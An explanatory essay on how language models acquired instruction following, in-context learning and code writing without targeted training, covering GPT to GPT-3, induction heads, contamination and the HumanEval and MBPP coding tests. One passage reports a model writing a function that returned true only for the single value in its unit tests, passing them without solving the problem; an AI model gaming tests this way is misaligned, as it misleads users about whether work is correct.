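# Instruction following, code writing and self-explanation in language models that were not trained for them

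## What it means for a language model to have a skill it was not trained for

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and estimates which text is likely to come next. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers run an enormous amount of writing through the network, most of it from the web, and adjust the parameters to improve the estimates. From about 2018, researchers noticed that models built this way could also do other things, such as translating a sentence or doing a sum, if someone typed a suitable request.

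Three of these abilities are now in everyday use. Models follow instructions ("Summarise this letter in two sentences"), write programs ("Write a Python function that returns the second-largest number in a list"), and explain their own answers ("Is 91 a prime number? Explain how you reached your answer").

In one sense, nobody trained these models to follow instructions, write code or explain themselves, but their training text is full of instructions, programs and explanations. How remarkable the abilities are therefore depends on exactly what the training left out.

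### Predicting the next token

Before text reaches a model, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies range from tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries. Given the tokens so far, the network produces a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

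To write text, the program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. Developers usually adjust the probabilities to make the likely tokens even more likely. Each unlikely token is rare, but there are so many of them that without this adjustment the program would pick one often enough to produce odd sentences.

Training uses the same probabilities. The training text already contains the right answer at every position, namely the token that really came next, so nobody has to label anything. The training program looks up the probability p that the model gave to that token and charges a penalty called the cross-entropy loss:

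loss = −ln p

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it gave 0.25, the loss is 1.39, twice as much, because 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5 and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Complete confidence in the right token costs nothing, while the penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero. The probabilities of the wrong tokens do not appear in the formula, though they matter indirectly, since whatever goes to them is not available for the right one.

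For a passage of T tokens the program takes the average:

L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

A passage of two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, would have an average loss of 1.04. The program then calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the average, and makes those changes. For current models, it repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

This formula has no term for translation, programming or usefulness. A badly predicted comma counts as much as an equally badly predicted answer to a sum. But some tokens are hard to predict without something that works like knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin give the examples "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". They also show how a task can turn into a prediction. Suppose the text so far is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:". A good predictor will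 give "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is part of the text, it will do the same for "Darwin". The program has then answered the question just by continuing a document.

### From base model to assistant

This training is called pre-training, and a model that has had no other training is called a base model. A prompt is the text a user gives to a model.

How well a base model does a task depends heavily on how the user writes the prompt. The standard terms for types of prompt come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters. A zero-shot prompt describes the task in ordinary language, without worked examples. A few-shot prompt includes some examples, typically between 10 and 100 in the paper's tests. For translation into French, it might list "bread: pain" and "milk: lait"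 and end with "cheese:". The examples don't change the model's parameters, so whatever the model gets from them lasts only as long as the prompt. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, a term they chose to leave open whether the examples teach the model a new task or only help it recognise one from its training text.

Base models are unreliable assistants. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, reproduce a case from early work with GPT models in which a model given the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" produced "The small dog crossed the road." This is a plausible continuation of the text, but it is useless as a reply because it doesn't translate the phrase.

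Developers deal with this first by instruction tuning. They collect thousands or even millions of instructions, each with a good response, and continue training the model on them. The data changes, but the loss is still next-token loss. As a result, nobody can tell from the formula alone whether developers trained a model for a task. For example, a model tuned on ten thousand translations and a model whose web data included a few translations were both, formally, trained only to predict tokens.

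The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. In one of the textbook's examples, the prompt asks whether garlic helps with colds, and the preferred reply is that it can, but may make you stink. A separate model learns to predict these preferences. Developers then adjust the language model to produce replies with high predicted approval, which replaces the earlier goal of matching text.

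Current training recipes have more steps. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes how a family of six open models was built, with a stage called mid-training between the two halves of the older scheme. Mid-training keeps the next-token loss but applies it to about 1.9 trillion tokens of selected text, with more instruction following, code and reasoning, as well as records of AI agents at work. The largest model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which an automatic check often judges whether it succeeded at a task such as a search. Instruction following is one of the five areas this reinforcement learning covers. A finished assistant of this kind is therefore poor evidence of what next-token prediction alone can produce, and base models are better evidence, provided we know what they were trained on.

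### Three meanings of "not trained for"

Saying that nobody trained a model to translate can mean that translation was not an explicit training goal, that nobody made a data set for it, or that the training text contains no examples of it. These are very different claims, and evidence for one is often used to support another.

The weakest claim is that no training objective specified the task, and this is extremely common. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), an article by Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani, gives the example of GPT-3 multiplying two-digit numbers without explicit training to do so. The same is true of everything a base model can do apart from predicting text, including spelling and irony, because prediction was its only training objective. The claim concerns only the loss, so it leaves open what the training data contained.

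Whether anybody made a data set for the task depends on people's purposes. Web pages contain lists of frequently asked questions with their answers, the same notice in two languages, and articles with summaries at the top. Jurafsky and Martin point out that such pages give a model many natural examples of useful tasks. The pages were written for human readers, so a base model that learns to answer questions from them has learned from plenty of examples that nobody prepared for that purpose.

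Recent base models have often been trained on examples of the skills in question. The pre-training data of *K2-Horizon* totals about 21.6 terabytes, of which 159 gigabytes is instruction-following text in the style of instruction-tuning data. That is under one per cent of the total, but still a great deal of text. Roughly 10 trillion of the pre-training tokens are synthetic (generated by software), and other parts of the data were produced to teach coding, mathematics and planning. A model that has had only this pre-training is a base model by the usual definition, as GPT-3 was, but it would be much less surprising if it followed instructions well.

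An ability would be really astonishing only if the training text contained no example of it. That is also the hardest claim to establish, partly because it is unclear what counts as an example. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words, such as "Gigamuru", supposedly a Japanese musical instrument, and the model used them in sensible sentences. The training text presumably contained no sentence about a Gigamuru, but it certainly contained examples of the same kind: sentences about people playing musical instruments, and dictionary entries that define a word and then use it.

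Searching the training text does not settle the matter either, because the usual searches look for matching strings of words and can therefore flag harmless overlaps or miss relevant text. When Brown and colleagues searched for overlaps of about 13 words between GPT-3's training text and its tests, they flagged more than 90 per cent of the items in three reading-comprehension tests. For every flagged item they inspected, the training text contained the passage but not the questions and answers.

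The opposite error is probably more serious. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for equivalents of test problems, meaning items in different words or code that would teach a model enough to solve the problem. They searched all of the data from the later training stages and a one per cent sample of the pre-training text. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python exercises. The 13-word rule would have caught 0.10 per cent of these equivalents, and all the standard filters together 0.57 per cent. A language model judged hundreds of near matches for each problem, which was bound to produce some false positives, so a stronger model rechecked the pairs it flagged. Even if the true share of MBPP problems with an equivalent is somewhat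 below 100 per cent, a clean result from an ordinary filter is very weak evidence that the training data contained no equivalent of a problem.

Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, concluded that there was no evidence of any ability without exposure to relevant training data, and no method for producing such evidence. They thought the question was hopeless for commercial models with secret training data. Cutting off the training text at an early date, as with vintage models, helps rule out such exposure. However, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report that their model of pre-1931 text can still give some details of the Second World War.

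For these reasons, an intermediate definition is the most workable. An untrained ability is something a model can do although no training goal or purpose-made data set targeted it. The training text may still contain examples of the ability, and it contained a great many of instructions and programs. Self-explanation is a slightly odd case. A model can learn what an explanation looks like from the many web pages where people explain how they reached an answer. But a correct account of why this particular model answered "no, 91 is 7 times 13" would have to describe the model's own computation, and pages written before the model existed cannot contain such a description.

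### Two meanings of "emergent"

Researchers often call abilities that a model was not trained for "emergent", a term that is also ambiguous. In the broad sense, it means that nobody designed the ability. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the phrase "discovered, not designed" and observes that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense. Programmers write the learning procedure, then have to test the trained network to find out what it can do.

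The narrower sense concerns scale, meaning the size of a training run in parameters, text or computation. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They described performance that typically stays close to random guessing up to some size and then rises well above it. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), academic papers use this definition most. Sudden emergence is a clearer name for it. Researchers disagree about whether the jumps are real or a product of how they score the answers.

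Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found both usages in the research literature and were satisfied with neither. They argue that in the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system can be described more simply by ignoring its smallest parts, as the equations of fluid flow ignore individual molecules. Emergence in this sense does not have to be abrupt.

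Abilities that nobody designed can develop gradually as models get larger. Brown and colleagues trained a series of models from 125 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion. Nobody had designed the abilities these models showed, and on most tasks performance rose fairly smoothly with size, whether or not the prompt contained examples. A sudden jump in performance also doesn't show that an ability was untrained. Rogers and Luccioni point out that if a small and a large model both learned from text that resembles the test, we would expect the large model to do better anyway, because it has more capacity to learn from that text.

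## 2018–2020: Tasks carried out from a prompt alone

OpenAI designed its first GPT model, in 2018, to be pre-trained on books and then fine-tuned, or trained further on a separate labelled data set for each task. It was not designed to take requests. The fine-tuned models worked well, and Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, wanted to know why. They suspected that the network had already learned to do parts of the tasks during pre-training because doing so helped it predict text. To check, they looked for ways to get answers from the base model without fine-tuning.

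### A verdict from two probabilities

One of their tests used sentences from film reviews, each either positive or negative. The researchers added the word "very" to the end of each sentence and compared the probabilities the model gave to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. They took the more probable of the two as the answer and ignored all other words. If "positive" got 0.002 and "negative" 0.001, the answer was "positive", although the model would hardly ever have written either word on its own.

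This crude method was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 91.3 per cent. The model was trained on some 7,000 unpublished books, in genres such as fantasy and romance, so it can't have seen many film reviews with verdicts attached.

Radford and colleagues found similar tricks for other tasks. For multiple-choice questions about a passage, they took the answer with the highest average log probability per token. To work out what a pronoun referred to, they replaced it with each candidate and checked which one made the rest of the sentence more likely. Many of the scores were poor, and a very simple baseline program did better on the reading questions. But the scores rose steadily as pre-training went on, while networks with random parameters did no better than chance,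 so the skill came from learning to predict text and not from the tricks. A person still had to turn each task into a comparison of probabilities before the model could do it.

### Summaries and translations from GPT-2

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced GPT-2, which wrote out its answers. They trained four models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as the first GPT. The training text came from eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of.

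People on online forums often introduce the summary of a long post with "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read". The researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article, let GPT-2 write 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences. They scored the result with ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. GPT-2 averaged 21.4, compared with 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article and 31.6 for the article's first three sentences. Without "TL;DR:", GPT-2 scored only 15.0, so the prompt had changed what the model was doing. The output looked like a summary but often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash.

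Translation surprised the researchers more, because they had deliberately removed pages in other languages from the training text. They found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes that remained, roughly a five-hundredth of what earlier projects had used to learn translation without paired texts. They prompted GPT-2 with a few English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, and then a final English sentence and an equals sign. They called this zero-shot, but by the later definition it is few-shot. Translations are usually scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, where it could draw on its much better knowledge of English, while the best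 system trained without paired texts scored 33.5.

The model's limited French may have come from translations in its English training text. Radford and colleagues searched that text and printed some examples. In one, a man says he hates the word "perfume" and thinks it sounds better in French, as "parfum". Another gives the phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" followed by its English translation, "Patented without government warranty". Because the writers of these English pages translated phrases for their readers, predicting the next token sometimes meant translating. The researchers had speculated beforehand that a large enough model would learn tasks that people demonstrate in passing. The examples make this explanation plausible, but they are few and hand-picked, and nobody removed such passages and retrained the model to see whether it could still translate.

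### GPT-3 and the effect of size

Brown and colleagues trained each of their eight models on 300 billion tokens and gave them all the same prompts. On translation from French to English, GPT-3 scored 21.2 BLEU with only an instruction, 33.7 with one example and 39.2 with 64 examples. French was much less scarce in its training text than in GPT-2's, since about 7 per cent of the words were not English. But a model can't learn French from one translated sentence, so the single example must have made it clearer to the model which of its existing skills to use.

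The researchers made up tasks that the training text was unlikely to contain. For arithmetic, they generated 2,000 random problems of each kind, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and accepted only exactly correct answers. For the letter tasks, they distorted 10,000 common words. The model had to turn "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into "succession", for example, or "lyinevitab" back into "inevitably". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the eight model sizes, with 50 examples in the prompt for arithmetic and 100 for the letter tasks.

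| Task | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 4.5 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 0.6 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
| Removing inserted symbols | 4.2 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Restoring rotated letters | 14.5 | 21.9 | 27.7 | 37.9 |
| Reversing a word | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Accuracy on arithmetic rises abruptly at the largest model sizes, while accuracy on the rotated-letter task rises fairly evenly with size. GPT-3 still got only 9.3 per cent of five-digit additions and 29.2 per cent of two-digit multiplications right.

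GPT-3 does not appear to have simply memorised the sums. The researchers searched its training text for the three-digit additions, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17 of the 2,000. A similar search found only 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. These searches would miss sums laid out in columns or tables, but the text would need a great many such tables to account for 80 per cent correct answers. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a 1, an error more likely to come from calculating an answer than from copying one.

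The letter tasks are the best evidence that a model can learn something from the prompt. With only an instruction, GPT-3 removed the inserted symbols from 8.3 per cent of the words. One example raised this to 45.4 per cent, and 100 examples raised it to 67.2 per cent. The same 100 examples raised the smallest model's score only from 0.0 to 0.1 per cent, so the ability to benefit from examples grew with model size. These tasks are harder than they look because the model receives tokens, which average about 0.7 of a word, and has to break them into letters that it does not receive separately.

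The test with invented words such as "Gigamuru" was informal and used one sentence written by a person as the example. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote a sentence in which people "screeghed at each other for several minutes" and then went for ice cream. The model produced a past tense that was not in the prompt, although the casual tone did not suit a sword fight. There were only five completions, but the researchers printed all of them and did not retry any.

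GPT-3 also did poorly on some tasks. No model could reverse a word, even after 100 examples. When the task was to decide whether two sentences used a word in the same sense, GPT-3 got 55.3 per cent with examples, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On most rounds of ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored close to the one-third expected from guessing. Brown and colleagues noticed that the last two tasks both involve comparing two pieces of text, and suspected that a network which reads only from left to right is badly suited to that. They also reported that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese would melt in the fridge.

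"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) suggests that the examples in a prompt may teach a model some tasks and only help it recognise others. The paper says that translation must be learned in pre-training, and that unscrambling letters and using invented words are the tasks most likely to be learned from the examples.

### How a fixed network can learn from its prompt

A language model can learn from worked examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Similarly, a spreadsheet formula that fits a straight line to whatever points someone enters stays the same, while its prediction for the next point depends entirely on the earlier ones. A language model is a far more complicated fixed formula, and the examples in the prompt are part of its input. Researchers have given three main accounts of why next-token training produces a formula that uses examples in this way.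 One is about what the network computes, one is about the parts that compute it, and one is about the text that makes this computation useful.

### Inferring a hidden task

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that documents are consistent. Short Wikipedia biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is, a hidden property that Xie and colleagues call a concept. In a few-shot prompt, the concept is the task that the examples share, and the model can infer it in the same way.

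If there is a limited list of possible tasks, the prediction is a weighted sum, the form in which *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) states the idea:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all tasks. The first factor is the probability of an output given the task, and the second is the probability of the task given the prompt so far.

Take the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was". Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two tasks are possible: giving nationalities, with a probability of 0.2 before any examples, and giving occupations, with 0.8. Suppose also that an answer like "German" has a probability of 0.6 if the task is nationalities and 0.1 if it is occupations. By Bayes' rule, we multiply each task's probability by how well it predicted the example, then rescale so that the two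 add up to 1:

- After "German", the products are 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so nationalities now has a probability of 0.6.
- After "Indian", they are 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so nationalities has 0.9.

If "Polish" has a probability of 0.7 under nationalities and 0.1 under occupations, the prediction is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. Without the examples, it would have been 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. The examples make it more likely that the task is to give Marie Curie's nationality, but they add no information about what that nationality is.

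Each example here multiplies the odds in favour of the right task by six, so the probability of the wrong one falls exponentially. The proof by Xie and colleagues uses similar reasoning, but also has to account for the unnatural joins between examples in a prompt. In a biography, "German" may be followed by "physicist" but hardly ever by "Mahatma Gandhi", so each such join is misleading evidence about what kind of text this is. They prove that the model's predictions still approach the best possible ones as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more information about the task than the joins destroy.

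They also built a small artificial data set in which every document had a known hidden concept. Networks trained on it learned in context, and did better with more examples and with longer ones. When the researchers removed the hidden concepts from the training data, in-context learning became much worse. Larger networks were better at in-context learning than smaller ones even when their training loss was the same. The theory cannot explain this difference because it assumes a perfect predictor.

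A more serious limitation is that the theory assumes the training text could teach the task in the prompt. This assumption suits translation very well. For removing random punctuation from words, the training text would have to contain something similar enough, perhaps pages of garbled text with corrections, and the theory then becomes hard to test on a real model.

### Induction heads

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked inside the network instead. GPT models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that let the network, at each position in the text, bring in information from earlier positions. An induction head is one that continues a pattern the text has already shown once. Suppose an article has mentioned "Anna Kowalczyk" and now reaches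 "Anna" again, and treat each name as one token. The process then has three steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer has already added to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Kowalczyk" therefore carries the information "comes after Anna".
2. At the second "Anna", the induction head, in a later layer, looks for earlier positions whose record matches the current token. It finds "Kowalczyk".
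3. The head copies the token at that position towards the output, which makes "Kowalczyk" more probable as the next token.

This works for a name that never occurred in training, because the rule is to match and copy, whatever the words are. The mechanism needs at least two layers, since the search relies on records that an earlier layer made.

Exact copying would not correctly complete the earlier translation prompt that ends with "cheese:", because it would repeat "pain" or "lait". Olsson and colleagues found heads in larger models that match similar items as well as identical ones, including some that point to the corresponding place in the same sentence in another language. A head of this kind could connect "cheese:" with the earlier English words, but the rest of the network would still have to supply "fromage".

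The evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning is strongest for small models. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure improved suddenly during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. One-layer models, which cannot form them, had no such improvement. Changing the design so that the heads could form more easily made the improvement come earlier, or appear in one-layer models too. Disabling the heads in small trained models removed much of the ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads formed at the same time as the measure improved. Better prediction late in a text is also much broader than doing a new task from examples, because it includes remembering a character's name.

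### Repeated patterns in ordinary text

Both accounts assume that using earlier patterns helps a model predict its training text. Chen and colleagues tested this in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024). They define parallel structures as pairs of phrases in the same document that follow a similar template, such as two sentences that each give a city and its country. They found these pairs automatically by checking whether briefly training a model on the earlier phrase made it better at predicting the later one. An improvement meant that the phrases had something in common, even if they shared no words.

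Chen and colleagues then continued training existing models on text with these structures removed. Accuracy on few-shot tasks fell by 51 per cent, compared with 2 per cent when they removed text at random. The drop persisted when they excluded simple word repetitions, so literal copying cannot fully explain it. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were easy because models of this size fail at harder ones. Since the models were not trained from scratch, we know only that such text helps maintain the ability, not whether it creates it.

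### What later work changed

The three accounts fit together better than their separate literatures suggest. Text contains many patterns that repeat within a document, a good predictor has to infer which pattern it is in, and attention heads that match and copy are one way to do so. None of the accounts requires the network to process the examples in a prompt differently from other text. But gaps remain between them. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists two for the Bayesian account: how a model gets its set of concepts from the training text, and how the examples in a prompt pick out the right one.

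In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found that induction heads matter less than previously thought. They compared them with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task as a whole, such as "give the French word". When they disabled each kind in turn in 12 models, few-shot performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training, so simple copying may be a stage in the development of the mechanism that few-shot performance mainly depends on.

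Sewon Min and colleagues returned to the question of whether models learn a task from the examples in a prompt or recognise one they can already do. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), they replaced the correct answers in few-shot prompts with random ones. This barely hurt the performance of 12 models, including GPT-3, on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The result suggests that the models mostly took the format and the kind of answer from the examples, and already had the skill.

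But Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, consistently reversed the answers in the prompt's examples, for instance by marking every positive review as negative. Small models mostly kept using the words in their normal sense. Large models followed the reversed labels, which they could only have got from the prompt. The Bayesian account may still hold if "the usual task with the labels swapped" counts as one of the tasks the model already knows, but if the model knows that many tasks, recognising a task is very hard to tell apart from learning one.

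## 2020–2021: Programs from a model not trained to program

In July 2020, OpenAI began letting selected outsiders try GPT-3, and some of them asked it for computer code. The tests published with the model had not included programming. Sharif Shameem, a web developer, typed short English descriptions of parts of a web page, such as "a button that looks like a watermelon", and GPT-3 wrote code that displayed them. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* (2020) reports this request and quotes John Carmack, a programmer famous for the game *Doom*, who called the discovery that GPT-3 could write code "almost accidental" and said it produced "a slight shiver".

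Programmers already had software that could finish a line of code. In adamj.eu's *Fun with GPT-3* (2020), a developer mentions using one such tool, the GPT-2-based TabNine, for about a year. Generating code from an English description was new. Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a round-up from that summer, lists several more examples. Shameem had moved on from layouts to small working web applications, and another user generated interface components from variable names alone.

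The newsletter *I build my ideas* (2020) describes how a designer used GPT-3 to produce drawings of phone apps. The designer gave it two examples of an app description followed by the same app in JSON, a strict format for structured data. GPT-3 then made up a description of a photo-sharing app and wrote matching JSON, with a heart icon and a chat bubble under each photo. A separate program turned the JSON into a drawing. The JSON printed in the newsletter lacks one quotation mark, which would stop most software from reading it, but the mark may have been lost in copying.

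OpenAI researchers found that GPT-3 could write simple Python functions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) call the ability rudimentary but say it excited them because nobody had explicitly trained GPT-3 to write code. At GitHub, someone had suggested working on code generation about every six months, and the answer had always been that the models weren't good enough. In recollections published by GitHub (2023), engineers say that GPT-3 at first solved about half of the short, self-contained problems they tried it on.

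### Judging programs by running them

Demonstrations like these don't show how often GPT-3 succeeded, since people post the results that impress them. Chen and colleagues built a much stricter test, called HumanEval, from 164 short Python problems. Each problem gives a function's name and inputs, followed by a docstring, which is a description at the top of the function. The model has to write the rest. A computer then runs the function on inputs with known answers, and the function must get every answer right. These checks are called unit tests, and each problem has 7.7 on average.

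One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from 0, which puts 5 and 7 in positions 0 and 2.

Chen and colleagues judged programs by running tests rather than by measuring their overlap with a correct program using BLEU, a score from translation research. Overlap is a poor guide to whether a program works, because renaming every variable doesn't affect what a program does, while changing one character may break it. When the researchers also calculated BLEU scores, programs that failed the tests often scored higher than programs that passed.

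They also wrote all the problems by hand, because solutions to existing exercises are widely available online. For example, more than ten public collections on GitHub contain solutions to problems from the competition site Codeforces. They acknowledge that writing a problem by hand does not guarantee that it is new.

A model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so the score depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. The simplest way to measure it is to have the model write exactly k programs for each problem, but then luck has a large effect on the result. Chen and colleagues had the model write a larger number of programs, n, and counted the number that passed, c. For each problem they then calculated

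pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and averaged the results over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that k programs picked at random from the n include no correct one.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem, 2 of them pass, and we want to estimate pass@5. Of the 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 programs, 56 include only programs that failed, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. If we repeated the whole experiment many times, these estimates would average out to the true value. A simpler formula treats 0.2 as each attempt's chance of success and gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. But 0.2 is itself only an estimate from ten programs, and Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula is biased, with results that average out below the true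 value. In practice they used 200 programs per problem.

Murati (2022), in *Language & Coding Creativity*, reprints eight attempts by Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on code, at a HumanEval problem about checking whether a number is prime. Three are correct. Four of the five failures look sensible but treat 1 as prime, although the docstring gives 1 as an example of a non-prime. A reader skimming the code could easily miss this mistake, but a unit test catches it.

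### The effect of adding code

Chen and colleagues tested GPT models on HumanEval and found that they scored close to zero. They compared these with GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two open models trained on the Pile, a varied collection of text, about 8 per cent of which was code from GitHub. They also tested Codex, which they made by further training GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub. (OpenAI says it reused the name Codex in May 2025 for an agent that works on several programming tasks at once.) The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems each model solved.

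| Model | Parameters | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models similar in size to GPT-Neo | – | near 0 | near 0 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6 | 27.7 |
| Codex | 85 million | 8.2 | 22.4 |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2 | 36.3 |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8 | 72.3 |

The comparison between GPT and GPT-Neo doesn't isolate the effect of code, because the rest of their training text also differed, but the extra code is by far the most plausible reason for the gap. A modest share of code in a general text collection was enough to take a model from solving almost no problems to solving one in nine on the first attempt. Concentrated training on code improved results much more. A Codex model with 300 million parameters did slightly better than GPT-J, which has 20 times as many.

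Starting from a pre-trained language model made Codex's training faster but did not improve the final result. This surprised Chen and colleagues, who had expected Codex to need GPT-3's broad knowledge of English to make sense of the docstrings. They suggest that the code data set was so large that the head start stopped mattering. Python files contain plenty of English in their comments and docstrings, so a model can presumably learn from them how descriptions relate to programs.

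Even Codex's training data did not fully match the test, because much of the Python on GitHub consists of things like configuration files and scripts rather than descriptions followed by short functions. Further training on tens of thousands of correct standalone functions raised the 12-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 28.8 to 37.7 per cent.

The near-zero score for GPT is hard to reconcile with the demonstrations of 2020 and with GitHub engineers' recollection of a model that solved half of their coding problems. Size may partly explain the difference. The paper's abstract gives GPT-3 a score of 0 per cent, but the GPT model that the paper specifically reports as solving no problems had 12 billion parameters, while the full GPT-3 had 175 billion. The tasks also differed, since a demonstration could succeed with a button slightly out of place, while a function that mishandled the number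 1 would fail. The GitHub engineers were looking back after three years, and the article doesn't say how hard the problems were or how many attempts the model had. The safest conclusion is that GPT-3 could produce working code for some simple requests, and that nobody in 2020 had published a good estimate of how reliably it did so.

### Models trained mostly on web pages

Google produced better evidence about large models that were not specially trained on code. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) tested models with between 244 million and 137 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia. Google had not specifically included source code files, but some of the web pages mixed code with ordinary text, such as tutorials and sites where programmers answer each other's questions. These pages made up 18.7 billion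 of the 2.81 trillion tokens, or about 0.7 per cent, counting both their code and their English.

The researchers made their own test, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). Crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python contributed 974 problems, each with a short description, a solution and three unit tests. The descriptions are deliberately plain, for instance "Write a python function to find the maximum of two numbers." Earlier in 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had tested models including GPT-3 on APPS, a set of 10,000 problems from programming competitions, and the models generally did badly. Austin and colleagues suspected that the style of competition problems hides the method needed to solve them.

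With a few worked examples in the prompt, the largest model solved 59.6 per cent of the MBPP test problems, where a problem counted as solved if any of 80 programs passed. Only about 17 per cent of the individual programs passed, and for many of the solved problems just one or two of the 80 were correct. Without worked examples, the model solved 43.2 per cent of the problems and about 10 per cent of its programs passed.

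The share of problems solved rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, while the share of individual programs that passed rose less regularly. On a set of 100 basic problems, 4.5 per cent of programs passed for a model with 8 billion parameters, 8.0 per cent for one with 68 billion and 20.8 per cent for the largest. These results make it more likely that the full GPT-3 would have scored above zero on HumanEval, but the two tests and the two companies' training texts differ too much to estimate how far above.

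The MBPP prompts showed the model all three tests that its program had to pass, so it could write a program that passed them without solving the problem. One problem asks for a function that recognises Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63. The only Woodall number in the tests was 383, and the model wrote a program that returned true only for 383. To measure how often this happened, the researchers wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model had solved 33 of them by the original tests, and 29 of those solutions also passed the harder ones, so about one success in eight was false. Showing the model only one test hardly changed its score, which also suggests that it rarely worked backwards from the tests.

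In many of the other mistakes, the model solved a more familiar problem than the one it was given. For example, when asked for the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, it returned the largest digit. Many web pages are about finding the largest item in a list. Austin and colleagues call these "linguistic off-by-one" errors, because a small difference in wording makes a large difference to the meaning.

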